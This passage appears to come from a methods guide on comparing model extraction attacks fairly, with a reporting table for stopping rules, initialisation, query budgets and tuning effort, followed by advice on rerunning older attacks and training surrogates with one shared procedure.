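| Stopping rule | rule for ending training and choosing a checkpoint, fixed before testing | patience, validation score, largest number of epochs, checkpoint used |
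| Initialisation policy | random or pretrained weights; retraining or warm starts between rounds | pretraining data, whether saved weights return each round, whether the optimiser resets |
| Queries | total budget, including validation labels | number used for starting samples, validation and training |
| Tuning effort | number of settings tried and the data used to choose them | settings tried, ranges searched, extra queries used |

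Researchers should also report how many weight updates each surrogate received and how agreement changed with the number of queries. An attack may stop improving well before it uses up its query budget, which a single final score can't show.

Tuning effort is the hardest thing to keep equal between attacks. Researchers usually know their own attack best and have tried many versions of it, but they may run an older attack only once, with its published settings. For example, when Nguyen and colleagues reran Rosenthal and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, it scored below the original result, and this shortfall was larger than the newer attack's lead over the rerun. Before claiming an improvement, researchers should check that their rerun of the older attack comes close to the published result on a similar target.

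Giving every attack identical settings can be unfair, because a learning rate that suits one set of queries may be poor for another. Researchers could instead tune the settings separately for each attack, using the same number of trials. They could then train new surrogates on every attack's stored answers with one common procedure. If an attack still leads under the common procedure, its queries are probably better, but if it leads only with its own settings, its advantage probably comes from training.
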